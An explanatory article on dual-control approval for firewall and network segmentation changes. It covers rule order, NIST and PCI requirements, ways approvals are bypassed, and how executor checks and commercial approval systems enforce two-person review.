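# Dual-control approval for firewall and network segmentation changes

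## Firewalls, network segments and how changes to them are made

Dual-control approval for network changes means that a change to an organisation's firewalls, or to the way it divides its network, takes effect only after two authorised people approve it. Firewalls determine which computers can exchange traffic. Organisations change them constantly because new applications need new connections and old ones fall out of use. One careless change can expose a sensitive system to thousands of machines without anything appearing to break. How much protection a second approval adds depends on how firewalls apply their rules and on who handles a change from the first request until it takes effect on the network.

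### Rules and their order

Computers send data across a network in packets, each carrying the addresses of the sending and receiving machines. A firewall is a device or program that inspects packets on their way from one network or machine to another and either passes or drops them. The simplest firewalls work from a list of rules, each of which combines conditions with an instruction to allow or block the packets that meet them. According to *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), a guide for US federal agencies, a rule can test a packet's source address, destination address, protocol (the conventions the two machines use to exchange data, such as TCP), port and direction of travel. A port is a number that identifies one service on a machine; web servers commonly use port 80.

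An application team might ask for its 256 servers, at addresses 10.20.4.0 to 10.20.4.255, to be allowed to reach a payments database at 10.50.8.10 on port 5432. The correct rule allows TCP traffic from 10.20.4.0/24 to 10.50.8.10 on that port. The number after the slash sets the size of the range. Each address has 32 binary digits, and "/24" fixes the first 24, which leaves 8 free and covers 2⁸ = 256 addresses. A "/16" leaves 16 free and covers 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Lowering the number by one doubles the range.

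A firewall usually holds many rules, and several may fit the same packet. Many products read the list from the top and apply the first rule that matches. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) numbers the rules in its network access control lists, which filter traffic into and out of one section of a customer's network, from 1 to 32766. According to AWS's *Control subnet traffic with network access control lists*, evaluation starts at the lowest number and stops at the first match. A short list for the payments database might look like this:

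| Order | Action | Source | Destination | Protocol and port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Allow | 10.20.4.0/24 | 10.50.8.10 | TCP 5432 |
| 200 | Block | 10.20.0.0/16 | 10.50.8.10 | Any |
| Last | Block | Any | Any | Any |

A connection from 10.20.4.17 matches rule 100 and passes, although rule 200 would have blocked it. A connection from 10.20.9.17 does not match rule 100, so it reaches rule 200, which blocks it. If an engineer swaps the two rules, the application loses access to its database, even though the wording of both rules is unchanged. Engineers sometimes move rules for reasons unrelated to security. Scarfone and Hoffman, for example, advise placing the rules most likely to match near the top to make the firewall faster.

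First match is common but not universal. In the packet filter of the OpenBSD operating system, the last matching rule decides whether a packet passes, and a packet that matches no rule passes. Scarfone and Hoffman also mention products that check blocking rules before allowing rules. Anyone who reviews a rule therefore has to know its position in the list and which product will apply it.

The last rule in the table is a default block, which drops any traffic the organisation has not expressly permitted. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend this arrangement, which they call "deny by default", for both inbound and outbound traffic. With a default block in place, users complain when a rule allows too little, because an application stops working, but nobody has reason to complain when a rule allows too much.

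### Firewalls that track connections

When an application server queries the database, packets travel both ways, and firewalls differ in how they treat the replies. A stateless firewall checks each packet without reference to earlier ones, so administrators have to write a separate rule for replies. That rule often has to cover a wide range of ports, because a reply goes to whatever port the client used.

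According to Scarfone and Hoffman, a stateful firewall checks each attempt to open a connection against its rules. If a rule permits the attempt, the firewall adds an entry to a table, recording both addresses, both ports and the state of the connection. Once the two machines have completed their opening exchange, the state changes from "initiated" to "established", and further packets that match the entry pass. The table also defeats a simple forgery in which an attacker marks a packet as belonging to an established connection, because the firewall finds no matching entry. Since the firewall passes packets that match an existing entry, a connection already in the table can continue after the rule that admitted it has changed.

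Many networks contain both types. On AWS, network access control lists are stateless, while security groups, which guard individual machines, are stateful and let replies out regardless of the outbound rules. The application team's request may therefore need one rule in a security group but two in a network access control list, and a reviewer who confuses them can mistake an incomplete draft for a complete one.

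### Why organisations divide their networks

A firewall at the outer edge of a network has no effect on traffic between two machines inside it. Intruders take advantage of this through lateral movement, using one compromised machine or account to reach others that hold more valuable data. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) lists lateral movement among the most common techniques of attackers who have gained a foothold.

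The usual countermeasure is segmentation, which divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them so that an intruder in one part cannot freely reach the rest. Scarfone and Hoffman give the example of an accounting department with its own inner firewall, which keeps everyone outside the department away from the accounting database. NSA calls divisions on this scale macro segmentation and uses micro segmentation for finer ones that separate users, applications or workflows within a department. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explains the reasoning behind the finer divisions in *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), arguing that designers should presume breaches will occur and build the network so that each one does limited damage.

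NSA's example is the 2013 theft of about 40 million payment card numbers from an American retailer. The thieves first obtained login credentials from a heating and air-conditioning contractor, which had access to the retailer's network to monitor energy use and temperatures. They then moved to the point-of-sale systems and installed malicious software. Relying on press coverage and a US Senate committee's analysis, NSA concludes that segmentation and access control would likely have kept the contractor's access away from the payment systems. Nobody can test that conclusion, but monitoring a shop's temperature clearly does not require access to its tills.

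Once a network has inner boundaries, reachability, meaning which machines can send traffic to which others, depends on all the rules and routes together. Scarfone and Hoffman describe a case in which the administrator of an inner firewall leaves out a restriction because the outer firewall already imposes it, and a different administrator later relaxes the outer firewall. Each decision seemed reasonable to the person who made it, but together they expose the machines behind the inner firewall. Scarfone and Hoffman suggest repeating the relevant outer rules on each inner firewall, though they acknowledge that this may be difficult when the equipment comes from different manufacturers.

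### From request to running rule

*Firewall Management Essentials* (Rothman, 2013), written for the security research firm Securosis, describes a typical process for changing a firewall. Staff check that the requester is authorised to ask for the change and decide how urgent it is. They test the change and approve or refuse it. If they approve it, they deploy it and confirm that it works. Somebody outside the operations team then audits the result and matches it to the original request. For a data breach in progress or a newly discovered attack, Rothman recommends a documented faster process that still requires proper authorisation and includes a way to restore the earlier configuration if the change goes wrong.

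The process involves three roles. The *proposer* drafts the change and submits it for approval. This is usually a network engineer, because the application team that requests the change seldom writes the rule itself. The *approver* has the authority to allow or refuse the change, and should check the draft against both the request and the organisation's policy. The *executor* is the person or service whose credentials apply the approved change to the network. In many organisations this is an automated service with its own account. The workflow does not by itself require a different person in each role, so one engineer with enough privileges can draft, approve and apply a rule, and the record will still look in order.

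Rothman wants each change documented with the names of its requester and approver, and Scarfone and Hoffman recommend a comment on each rule explaining why it exists. They warn that rulesets grow quickly, and that a firewall that began with a few entries for email and outbound traffic will probably have far more by the end of its first year. Two years later, the comment may be a reviewer's only evidence of whether a broad rule was deliberate.

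Suppose the engineer handling the application team's request mistakenly writes a draft that allows 10.20.0.0/16 instead of 10.20.4.0/24. According to AWS's *Network ACL rules*, when someone enters a range through the command line or the programming interface, AWS automatically changes the address to the start of the range, so 100.68.0.18/18 becomes 100.68.0.0/18. By the same arithmetic, an engineer who got only the number after the slash wrong, typing 10.20.4.0/16, would end up with 10.20.0.0/16.

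The rule now admits 65,536 addresses, 256 times as many as the team asked for, and 65,280 of them do not need to reach the payments database. Many of the addresses may be unused, but any machine at one of them can now open a connection to port 5432. An intruder on such a machine can try stolen passwords against the database or look for a flaw in its software. In the list above, the wide rule would also replace rule 100 and match before rule 200. The explicit block in rule 200 would then no longer stop anyone in that range from reaching the database on port 5432, although an auditor would still see it in the list.

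The executor applies the change and the team tests it. The application connects, the queries return, and the engineer closes the ticket. Functional tests cannot reveal the fault because the application works. For new firewalls, Scarfone and Hoffman say staff should verify both that permitted traffic passes and that all other traffic is blocked. An attempt to connect from 10.20.9.17 would expose the error, but the team wanted a working application and has no reason to test that connection. If nobody does, the approver's review of the draft is the only chance to catch the error before it takes effect.

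### Which changes are security-critical

A change is security-critical if it alters who can reach what. The payments rule is an obvious case, but reachability can also change without anyone editing a rule. On AWS, a subnet (a section of the network) can have only one access control list at a time. Attaching a new list removes the old one, so a single reassignment replaces every rule that applied there. Changing routes can also alter reachability. AWS describes a scenario in which a payment service loses contact with a shared database because someone attached the wrong routing table to a connection between two networks during a migration.

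Rothman suggests that simple network changes and the reordering of existing rules carry a reasonable level of risk and suit automation, while new applications and new entitlements need more scrutiny. The extra scrutiny seems right, but the claim about reordering is doubtful for firewalls that apply the first matching rule, because moving an allow rule above a block rule can open a path just as adding a new rule can.

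A change is also security-critical if it alters the controls that would reveal a mistake. Such a change may neither tighten nor loosen access, the only two effects a rule change can have according to *Firewall Change Management*, a guide from FireMon, which sells firewall management software. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend real-time alerts whenever anyone modifies or disables a rule, and note that most firewalls also have settings for who may view or change the rules. If an engineer turns off those alerts, no path to the payments database opens, but someone could later open one unnoticed.

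### AI agents in this work

AI agents now do part of the proposer's job. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps and uses tools to carry them out. Help Net Security's *FireMon Agentic AI helps teams investigate access and prepare policy changes* describes a set of agents for network security teams that FireMon announced in October 2026. One agent investigates access, for example by finding which rules allow access to a given service. Another recommends firewall rules to meet an access requirement. A third prepares coordinated changes across several devices, fills in details such as rule names, and pauses when a person must choose between valid alternatives. It saves nothing until someone has reviewed and accepted the proposal, which then enters the change workflow but is not automatically deployed to the firewalls. The company claims that the agents save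 thousands of hours and make decisions more accurate, but the announcement contains no measurements to support either claim.

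## What dual control means and what it is confused with

If one engineer can draft, approve and apply a firewall rule for the payments database, the approval step adds no protection. Dual control requires two different people to agree to the same action, including the addresses, the port and the rule's place in the list. Both must have the authority to decide on the change and know enough to judge it, and neither may be able to complete it alone.

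People also use the term, and its synonyms dual authorization and two-person control, for arrangements that meet only some of these conditions. The difference is hard to see from outside because a log entry can look the same whether two engineers examined the change or somebody approved it without examining it.

### Origins of the rule

The best-known version of dual control protects nuclear weapons. In a launch centre for American Minuteman missiles, two officers compare the code in a launch order with a code in a sealed envelope, which is kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. To launch, they must turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both, and the crew of another launch centre must also turn its keys. US Air Force policy on critical weapons requires both people to know the task and be able to detect an incorrect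 or unauthorised step by the other.

The two officers confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out, but the president can decide to launch without a countersignature. Network changes can have the same gap when two engineers check that a rule matches its ticket but a single manager decided that the connection should exist.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes separation of privilege among its design principles for secure computers. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes the passage, which credits Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea was relevant to computers. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. A single accident, deception or breach of trust is then not enough to expose what the lock protects.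 This holds only while the keyholders judge separately, because one forged request can open the lock if both accept it at face value.

In a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military computer security, David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about fraud and false records. Accountants had long dealt with both by giving the steps of a transaction to different people, so that whoever orders goods does not also confirm their delivery and pay the invoice. Clark and Wilson called this separation of duty and built it into their rules for computer systems.

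The division of roles need not be permanent. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as he never issues a cheque for a voucher he prepared. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions that enforced a sensible policy of this general kind but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules. Network teams need the same flexibility. In a team of five, every engineer will propose some changes and approve others, so the system has to compare the proposer's and approver's names on each change and cannot rely on fixed job titles.

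### Two entries in the NIST catalogue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from which organisations select the ones they need. Two of these controls, AC-3(2) and CM-5(4), bear directly on network changes. Both are titled "Dual Authorization", but they differ in what the two people do. *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, on myctrl.tools, also provides the current text of the second.

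| | AC-3(2) | CM-5(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Privileged commands and other actions that the organisation names | Changes to system components and system-level information that the organisation names |
| The two people | Authorised | Qualified, with the skill to tell whether a proposed change correctly implements the approved one |
| Their task | Approve | Approve and implement |
| Concern | Risk from insiders | Correct implementation, and accountability of both people |

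An earlier wording of CM-5(4), reproduced by STIG Viewer, had two qualified people "implement" a change, without mentioning approval. That resembles the missile crew, where two people make sure that someone else's decision is carried out correctly. The current wording also involves them in the decision, though it still refers to "approved changes" as if an earlier approval existed. For the payments rule, two people following the older wording would check whether the draft matches the ticket, while under the current wording they could also ask whether the ticket is a good idea.

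In both entries, the organisation decides what to cover. It could therefore adopt AC-3(2) for other commands and leave out its firewalls. NIST does list router and firewall filtering rules as examples of security-relevant information, but under a different control. An organisation could also skip AC-3(2) altogether. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems*, which lists the controls NIST recommends as starting points for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, includes basic access enforcement at all three levels but does not include AC-3(2) at any of them.

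The specific actions that the catalogue names for dual authorization usually destroy data. NIST has separate entries for deleting backups and for wiping storage media, and Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces another for moving or deleting audit records. A firewall change destroys no data by itself, which may be why it has no entry of its own.

### Two people or three

Neither AC-3(2) nor CM-5(4) specifies whether the proposer counts as one of the two people required. An authorised engineer who submits a change has arguably agreed to it already, so one further approval would be enough. But an organisation can also read the text as requiring two approvers besides the proposer, for a total of three people. The phrase "approve and implement" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that both people do both jobs or that one approves the change and the other applies it.

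For the mistyped rule, the choice decides whether one person or two stand between 10.20.0.0/16 and the network. It matters more against an attacker. Suppose an intruder controls the proposer's account, any of 20 colleagues may approve, and each colleague's account has an independent 2 per cent chance of being under the intruder's control too. Suppose also that honest approvers would refuse the change. If one approval is enough, the intruder succeeds whenever at least one of the 20 accounts is compromised:

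1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

If the change needs two approvals, the intruder needs at least two compromised accounts:

1 − 0.98²⁰ − (20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹) ≈ 6 per cent

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and a single phishing campaign could capture several accounts at once, which would make the second approval less effective. With one approval and only three permitted approvers, the intruder's chance is 1 − 0.98³, also about 6 per cent. Cutting the list of approvers from 20 to three would therefore help about as much as adding another approval, but changes would wait longer when those three are busy.

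Under the four conditions, the proposer can count as one of the two required people if he or she has the authority and knowledge to judge the change. A trainee who drafts a rule from a template has neither, so the change needs two approvers. The question of whether the proposer counts also arises when the proposer is an AI agent.

### Controls that resemble it

Separation of duties is a broader practice than dual control. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes security rules for the payment card industry, defines it in the *PCI SSC Glossary* as dividing the steps of a function among several people so that no individual can subvert the process. Those people need not judge the same thing. If one engineer writes a firewall rule and a colleague applies it without reading it, they have separated their duties, but only one of them has agreed to the rule.

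The maker-checker process used by banks is closer to dual control. One employee enters a transaction and another confirms it before money moves. This is dual control with the maker counted as one of the two people, unless the checker can also edit. If a checker corrects the port number in a firewall rule and then releases it, the maker never saw the version that was released.

In peer review, a colleague reads a change and comments on it. The review meets all four conditions of dual control if the system blocks the change until the colleague approves it and the author cannot alter it after approval. If the author can apply the change despite an objection, the review is only advice.

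Organisations often use split knowledge together with dual control to protect cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that encrypt and decrypt data. Under split knowledge, each of two people holds a component that reveals nothing about the whole key. WithPCI's *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations*, a copy of the payment card rule on the subject, rules out simply cutting a key in two, because a person with half of a 128-bit key has only 2⁶⁴ possibilities left to try instead of 2¹²⁸. A sound method gives one person a random 128-bit number and the other the result of combining that number with the key, bit by bit, so that either component alone is compatible with every possible key.

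Split knowledge governs who can know a secret, while dual control governs who can act. Two people could combine their components of a key and then leave the whole key with one of them, who could use it alone. With firewall changes, unlike keys, each person has to see the whole rule to judge it.

Multi-factor login requires someone to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a smart card. Both proofs come from the same person, so it does not add a second person's judgement. It still helps dual control, because an intruder who steals an approver's password cannot approve changes with it alone.

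A change board is a committee that meets to approve planned changes. Even with six members, its sign-off is often further from dual control than a review by one colleague. The board typically approves a description, such as "allow the new application to reach the payments database", and an engineer writes or finishes the rule afterwards. If the engineer can apply the rule alone, it could open an address range the members never agreed to, such as 10.20.0.0/16. The process still needs the people NIST describes in CM-5(4), who would check that the rule correctly implements the change the board approved.

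### What payment card rules require for firewalls

If the payments database holds card numbers, its owner must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). The standard requires a formal change process for every change to a firewall's configuration. The owner must record the reason for the change, its security impact and "documented change approval by authorized parties". The owner must also test the change and keep a procedure for returning to a secure state if something fails. Assessors select changes from the actual configuration and check for matching approval records.

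None of this requires two approvals. "Parties" is plural, but the text sets no minimum number, and one authorized person's signature appears to satisfy it. The requirement also does not expressly bar a proposer with that authority from signing. Guidance on a neighbouring requirement, which covers the services and ports a company permits, comes closer to dual control by recommending that approvers be independent of the people who manage the configuration. However, that recommendation appears under "Good Practice" and is not part of the requirement that assessors test.

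The council uses the term dual control for cryptographic keys. Two or more people must authenticate before anyone can use a key or perform a key-management function, and nobody may use another person's password or PIN. The glossary defines the term more broadly as two or more separate entities, "usually persons", acting together to protect sensitive functions or information. A firewall change would fit that definition, but the firewall requirements do not use it. A company can therefore pass its assessment with one approver for each firewall change, so passing is not evidence of dual control over those changes.

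### Three purposes

Organisations want dual control for three purposes: to stop an insider who is malicious or whose account an intruder controls, to catch honest mistakes, and to establish who is accountable for a change. Saltzer and Schroeder list accident, deception and breach of trust, which cover mistakes and insiders but not accountability. NIST mentions only insiders in AC-3(2) and adds skill and accountability in CM-5(4).

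These purposes have different requirements. Protection against an insider requires that no one person can complete a change alone or control the other person's decision. Even an approver with little technical knowledge may help, for example by phoning an engineer whose account has submitted a strange request at 3 a.m. Catching mistakes requires a skilled and attentive reviewer. The reviewer does not need the power to block the change, because an engineer who typed /16 by accident will want to correct it. Accountability requires a record that ties each decision to one identifiable person.

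A scheme can therefore do well on one count and fail on another. Advisory peer review may catch a wrong address range, but it does not stop an engineer who intends harm and ignores the comments. Requiring two operators to turn physical keys can stop a lone saboteur but leave no record of who the operators were. If a director signs every firewall change, auditors know who approved it and the signature may deter some abuse, but a director who cannot read a firewall rule will not notice that it is 256 times too wide.

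Dual control does not rule out collusion, because two conspirators can meet all four conditions. It does force a malicious engineer to find a willing colleague and risk being exposed while looking for one. NIST suggests rotating the duty among different people to make such partnerships harder to maintain. That is sensible in a large organisation, but a small one may have only two or three people who understand the payments network. Rotating the duty beyond them would give some protection against collusion but make review less competent.

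### Hard cases

An engineer who submits a rule from an ordinary account and approves it from an administrator account breaks the condition that two different people take part. The software may not detect this, because it works with principals, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for the entities to which a system grants authorisations, and the engineer has two. A shared account causes the opposite problem, because several people appear in the log as one and nobody can tell afterwards who approved what.

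The PCI Security Standards Council accepts a version of the two-account arrangement for separation of duties where staff are few. Its example is a developer who has administrator rights in the development environment and a separate account with ordinary user rights in production, with extra procedures for accountability. That may be reasonable for a company with three technical employees, but it does not add a second person's judgement. The council is stricter about cryptographic keys. If any two of three components are enough to rebuild a key, someone who has held one component should not later receive another, because they would then know enough to rebuild the key.

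A manager who approves a change without reading it breaks the condition that both people agree to the same action. The manager has agreed to whatever the engineer wrote, trusting the engineer without judging the rule. If the manager could not have understood the rule anyway, the condition of competence fails too. Logs will not show that the manager skipped the reading, though approvals within seconds of the request suggest it.

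If the second person reviews a change after it is live, the proposer has already made it alone. The review may still be useful. The council requires companies to review firewall configurations at least once every six months, and reviewers could find and remove the /16 rule then. By that time, 65,280 addresses that didn't need access to the database might have had it for half a year. A review the next morning would shorten the exposure to a day, but an intruder may need only an hour.

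In another case, one approver agrees to a rule for 10.20.4.0/24, the proposer changes the draft to 10.20.0.0/16, and a second approver agrees to the edited version. The ticket shows two approvals, but they are for different actions. If the organisation requires two approvers besides the proposer, neither version has enough. The same problem can occur when the text of the rule does not change. On a firewall that applies the first matching rule, reordering the list between the approvals can change what the new rule does, so the second approver may not be approving the same effect as the first.

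Finally, an administrator may be able to switch off the approval requirement, apply a rule and switch the requirement back on. Dual control requires that neither person be able to complete the action alone, so this ability breaks it even if the administrator never uses it. Direct access to the firewall breaks it too if one person can log in and edit the rules. For dual control to hold, changing the approval setting must itself require two people, and no route to the firewall can bypass that setting outside a controlled emergency procedure.

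## How a system enforces two approvals

To enforce dual control, a system must tie each approval to one exact change and stop anything else from reaching the firewall. If someone edits the draft or reorders the rule list after an approval, a check fails and the system blocks the change. Suppose the payments database's firewall runs version 41 of its rule set, which does not yet include the application team's rule, and the company requires two approvers besides the proposer.

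### Submitting and approving an exact change

The proposer submits the exact rule and names the firewall, the rule's position in the list and the starting version, 41. The system computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the submission together with the full text of version 41. SHA-256, a widely used digest function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The same file always produces the same digest, changing /24 to /16 produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest.

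A much shorter digest would not be safe. If the system kept only 32 bits, a dishonest proposer could generate 65,536 harmless drafts and 65,536 dangerous ones that differ only in their comments. That makes 65,536² = 2³² pairs, of which one, on average, would share a digest. The proposer could then submit the harmless draft from that pair and apply the dangerous one. With all 256 bits, the proposer would need about 2¹²⁸ drafts of each kind.

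Approvers cannot judge a rule from its digest, so the system has to show them the rule and the list it will join, both taken from the data it used to compute the digest. If they read only the proposer's summary in a ticket, they may approve a rule they have never seen.

Each approver logs in separately, and the system records who approved which digest and when. Many systems send approval requests through chat or email, which gives intruders another way in. *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies* (2023), by the security testing firm Doyensec, lists forged and replayed messages among the common flaws in such systems. An approval that arrives by message should therefore carry proof of who sent it and which digest it covers.

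Separate logins also offer less protection if both approvers use the same kind of computer. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), point out that an intruder who can compromise one centrally managed workstation can probably compromise several. For very risky operations, they suggest that the requester also confirm the request on a specially secured phone. The phone does not protect against a malicious requester, so they recommend using it alongside a second person's approval.

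The company must also decide how many people may approve and how many of them must agree. Suppose each approver has a 70 per cent chance of being available before the request expires, and an intruder again has a 2 per cent chance of controlling each approver's account. These invented figures give the following results:

| Rule | Enough approvers available | Intruder controls enough accounts |
|---|---|---|
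| 2 of 3 | 78% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 0.38% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 0.008% |

Adding two people to a list of three approvers prevents most delays but triples an intruder's chance of getting the required approvals. Requiring a third approval reduces that chance to below its original level but brings back some of the delays.

### What the executor checks

The executor should check the approvals when it applies the change, because circumstances may have changed since people gave them. It first recomputes the digest of the change it is about to apply. If the proposer has widened the source to 10.20.0.0/16 since the first approval, the digest no longer matches and the executor refuses the change.

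The executor then compares the approvers' identities with each other and with the proposer's, which prevents self-approval. This comparison has to link accounts to people, including any account that an engineer's AI agent uses. The executor also checks whether both approvers still have authority over this firewall. One of them may have changed jobs since approving, or the security team may have suspended an account after a phishing attack.

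An expiry date guards against stale approvals. Suppose two people approve the payments rule in February, but the team postpones its launch and moves to other servers. In April the company gives 10.20.4.0/24 to visitors' laptops. If the executor then applied the rule, visitors could connect to the payments database, even though the text of the rule and the firewall's configuration had not changed since the approvals. A limit of a few days makes this much less likely.

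The executor also has to confirm that the firewall still runs the starting version, because two changes that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the payments rule has gone in, creating version 42. Rule 100 allows the team's 256 addresses to reach the database, rule 200 blocks the rest of 10.20.0.0/16, and a default block comes last. Two engineers now propose changes:

- One wants to delete rule 200, because the default block already stops the same traffic.
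- The other wants a new rule 300 that lets 10.20.0.0/16 reach every database in 10.50.8.0/24 on port 5432. The approvers agree because rule 200 still protects the payments database.

If both changes take effect, 65,280 addresses that do not need the payments database can reach it through rule 300, because rule 200 no longer blocks them. With a version check, whichever change is applied first creates version 43, and the executor rejects the other because its approvals are for version 42. When the engineer resubmits the rejected change, the approvers can see how the list has changed.

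On a busy firewall, this check also refuses many harmless changes. If other changes land at random at an average of ten every 24 hours, there is only a 19 per cent chance (e^(−10/6)) that a request's starting version will still be in place after four hours. The system can ignore changes to rules that could never match the same packets as the proposed rule, because they cannot alter its effect on that firewall. The two engineers' changes would still conflict under this narrower check. The check should also cover any other firewall on which the safety of the change depends, since somebody may have relaxed its rules in the meantime.

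The executor has to block other changes between checking a change and applying it, or two changes could both pass the check against version 42. Doyensec recommends putting all operations in one queue for this reason. After applying the change, the executor marks the approvals as used. Otherwise a rollback could restore the starting rule set and make the old approvals valid again. It then records the approvals and the digest of the new rule set. Barrett and colleagues recommend logging such digests because auditors can use them to find the reviewed file and spot configurations that nobody approved.

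### Why the check has to sit where the change takes effect

An administrator who can log in to the firewall and type a rule directly can bypass all of these checks. The workflow then records only what people intended, while the firewall runs whatever the administrator typed. The firewall must therefore reject changes from every source except the executor.

Google describes such a design in another chapter of the same book. Its engineers send administrative commands to a program called Tool Proxy instead of running them directly on servers. In the book's example, the proxy checks that the sender belongs to a group of administrators, waits for approval from a member of a separate group of lead administrators, then runs the command and returns the result. Google changed the servers to accept administrative actions only from the proxy and to refuse direct connections except in emergencies.

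Tool Proxy is part of a project to have every production change made by automation, validated in advance by software or made through an audited emergency route. Google estimates that the project could have prevented or mitigated about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated. This figure covers the whole project and counts only outages, so it does not measure how much second approvals improve security.

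A single gateway attracts intruders. Google limits the danger by running each request under the requester's identity and giving the proxy no high privileges of its own. An executor with its own firewall credentials is a greater risk, because an intruder who controls it can skip every check. Barrett and colleagues suggest signing each configuration independently of the service that delivers it. An intruder who controls only the delivery service then cannot install a malicious configuration on equipment that verifies the signatures.

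Someone may still be able to bypass a well-designed gateway. STIG Viewer's *Network Device Management Security Requirements Guide* (2025), a copy of US defence requirements, calls for one local account on each device in case the central login server fails. Anyone who knows that account's password could change the rules alone, so the organisation has to treat the account as emergency access. Regularly comparing the firewall's rules with the last approved digest would reveal a direct edit, but only after it had taken effect.

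### The US defence firewall requirements

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) included a two-person rule in its firewall guide of December 2012. STIG Viewer reproduces the rule in *The firewall implementation must enforce a two-person rule for changes* (2012). Inspectors had to record a finding if an organisation required the rule but had not configured the firewall to automate it.

According to another entry in the same guide, also on STIG Viewer (2012), dual authorization "is not a function provided by the firewall". Organisations that needed it were to use AAA services, the central systems that authenticate administrators and authorise and record their actions. Together, the two entries required administrators to configure a function that, by the guide's own account, firewalls lacked. Using AAA services was more practical, but they enforce dual control only if they can hold a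 command until a second person approves it.

By July 2013, DISA's guide to managing network devices also included dual authorization. The version on STIG Viewer (2013) required it only if the organisation's own policy did, so an organisation with no such policy could pass without it.

The requirements have since moved away from two-person control. DISA's *Firewall Security Requirements Guide* (2025) contains 34 rules, mostly about filtering traffic and keeping traffic logs. One requires firewalls to use updated rules immediately, so any second approval has to come before the firewall receives the change. The device-management guide of September 2025 has 105 requirements, and none of their titles mentions dual authorization or a second person. One requirement, on STIG Viewer (2025), closely follows the 2012 wording. It still limits changes to "qualified and authorized individuals" and expressly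 covers configuration and access control lists, but its description no longer mentions a two-person rule, so a single authorized administrator could apparently satisfy it.

### Five designs compared

Google's Tool Proxy and several other documented systems hold a change until a second person agrees. Others are described in AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, cloud data provider Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, IBM's *Dual authorization* and Juniper's *Change Control Workflow Overview*. IBM's system protects configuration data and administrators' roles, and Juniper's covers firewall policies.

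| System | An approval covers | Approvals | Time limit | How the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | One command | One in the published example | None given | The proxy runs it |
| AWS | One request for a listed operation | At least 2, from a team of 3 to 20 | 24 hours | Automatically |
| Snowflake | One exact database statement | 1 to 20 (default 2) | 1 to 14 days to approve (default 3), then 3 to run | The requester runs it again |
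| IBM | One administrator's committed change | One from another administrator | None given | On approval |
| Juniper | A change request for one policy | One | 7 days by default | The requester installs it |

Google's proxy holds the command while it awaits approval, so the requester has no separate draft to edit afterward. A command can still be too vague. If it names a configuration file, someone could change the file's contents before the command runs, unless the system also prevents that. Barrett and colleagues also warn about approvals that add someone to a privileged group. The approver then agrees to everything that person can do as a member, whereas approving one narrow action makes clear what will happen.

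AWS's Multi-party approval cannot protect the payments rule because, according to *What is Multi-party approval?*, it supports only a fixed list of operations in AWS's backup and payment cryptography services. Network access control lists and security groups are not on the list. For the operations that are, AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes some of the executor's checks. AWS carries out the operation as soon as enough people approve, provided the requester still has the necessary permissions. It treats a lack of response as a rejection. The requester cannot substitute another operation after approval. However, the last approver determines when the operation runs, so a firewall change handled this way could take effect when nobody is watching for problems.

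Snowflake ties approval most explicitly to exact wording. The requester has to run the approved statement again, and Snowflake matches it to the request. The feature became generally available in August 2026, according to Kawabata (2026). It covers network policies, which control the addresses from which people can connect to a Snowflake account. At the longest settings, the requester can run a statement up to 17 days after submitting it, and by then other changes may have altered its effect.

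By default, Snowflake counts the requester's own approval if the requester is on the approver list. With the default of two approvals, one other person must still approve the change. If an administrator lowers the number to one, a requester on the list can approve the change alone. Snowflake recommends at least two approvals for every rule.

IBM requires the approval to come from a different user ID, which would not stop an engineer with two accounts. In IBM's system, a pending change locks the data, and rejecting it restores the earlier version and removes the lock. Juniper locks a policy while someone edits it, to prevent conflicting changes. These locks provide some of the protection of a version check, but none of the five descriptions mentions comparing the current configuration with the one the approvers saw.

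Juniper's system is the only one of the five built for firewall rules, but its approvals may not cover everything it installs. Each request covers one policy, so one ticket may need several requests, as Juniper's *Creating a Firewall or NAT Policy Change Request* notes. If the application team's connection crosses two firewalls with separate policies, an approver could accept half of the change without seeing the other half. According to the overview, every session must be approved before anyone installs a policy, yet publishing a policy deletes all its change requests and sends all current changes to the device. Unless the software also restricts publishing, someone could publish a policy to install a rule that is still waiting for approval.

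### Who can change the approvers, the policy and the logs

An administrator who cannot approve a change alone may still be able to edit the approver list. They can add a second account of their own, approve the change with it and then remove it. Every check passes unless the executor links both accounts to the same person. Doyensec warns that if engineers can edit group membership, through the approval system or by any other means, an attacker can do the same and bypass the system entirely.

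AWS requires an approval team to agree to changes in its own membership or threshold. But someone who controls approvers' logins may be able to vote as them without changing the team. In February 2026, AWS began requiring a one-time code for each vote, to stop administrators of its identity service from resetting approvers' credentials and impersonating them. AWS emails the six-digit code to the approver, who has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. Three random guesses have a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of success, but an administrator who can also read the approver's email could get the code there.

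Snowflake protects the approvers' accounts as well as the list. It requires approval to reset an approver's password, change their email address, or change the single sign-on settings that determine who can log in as an approver.

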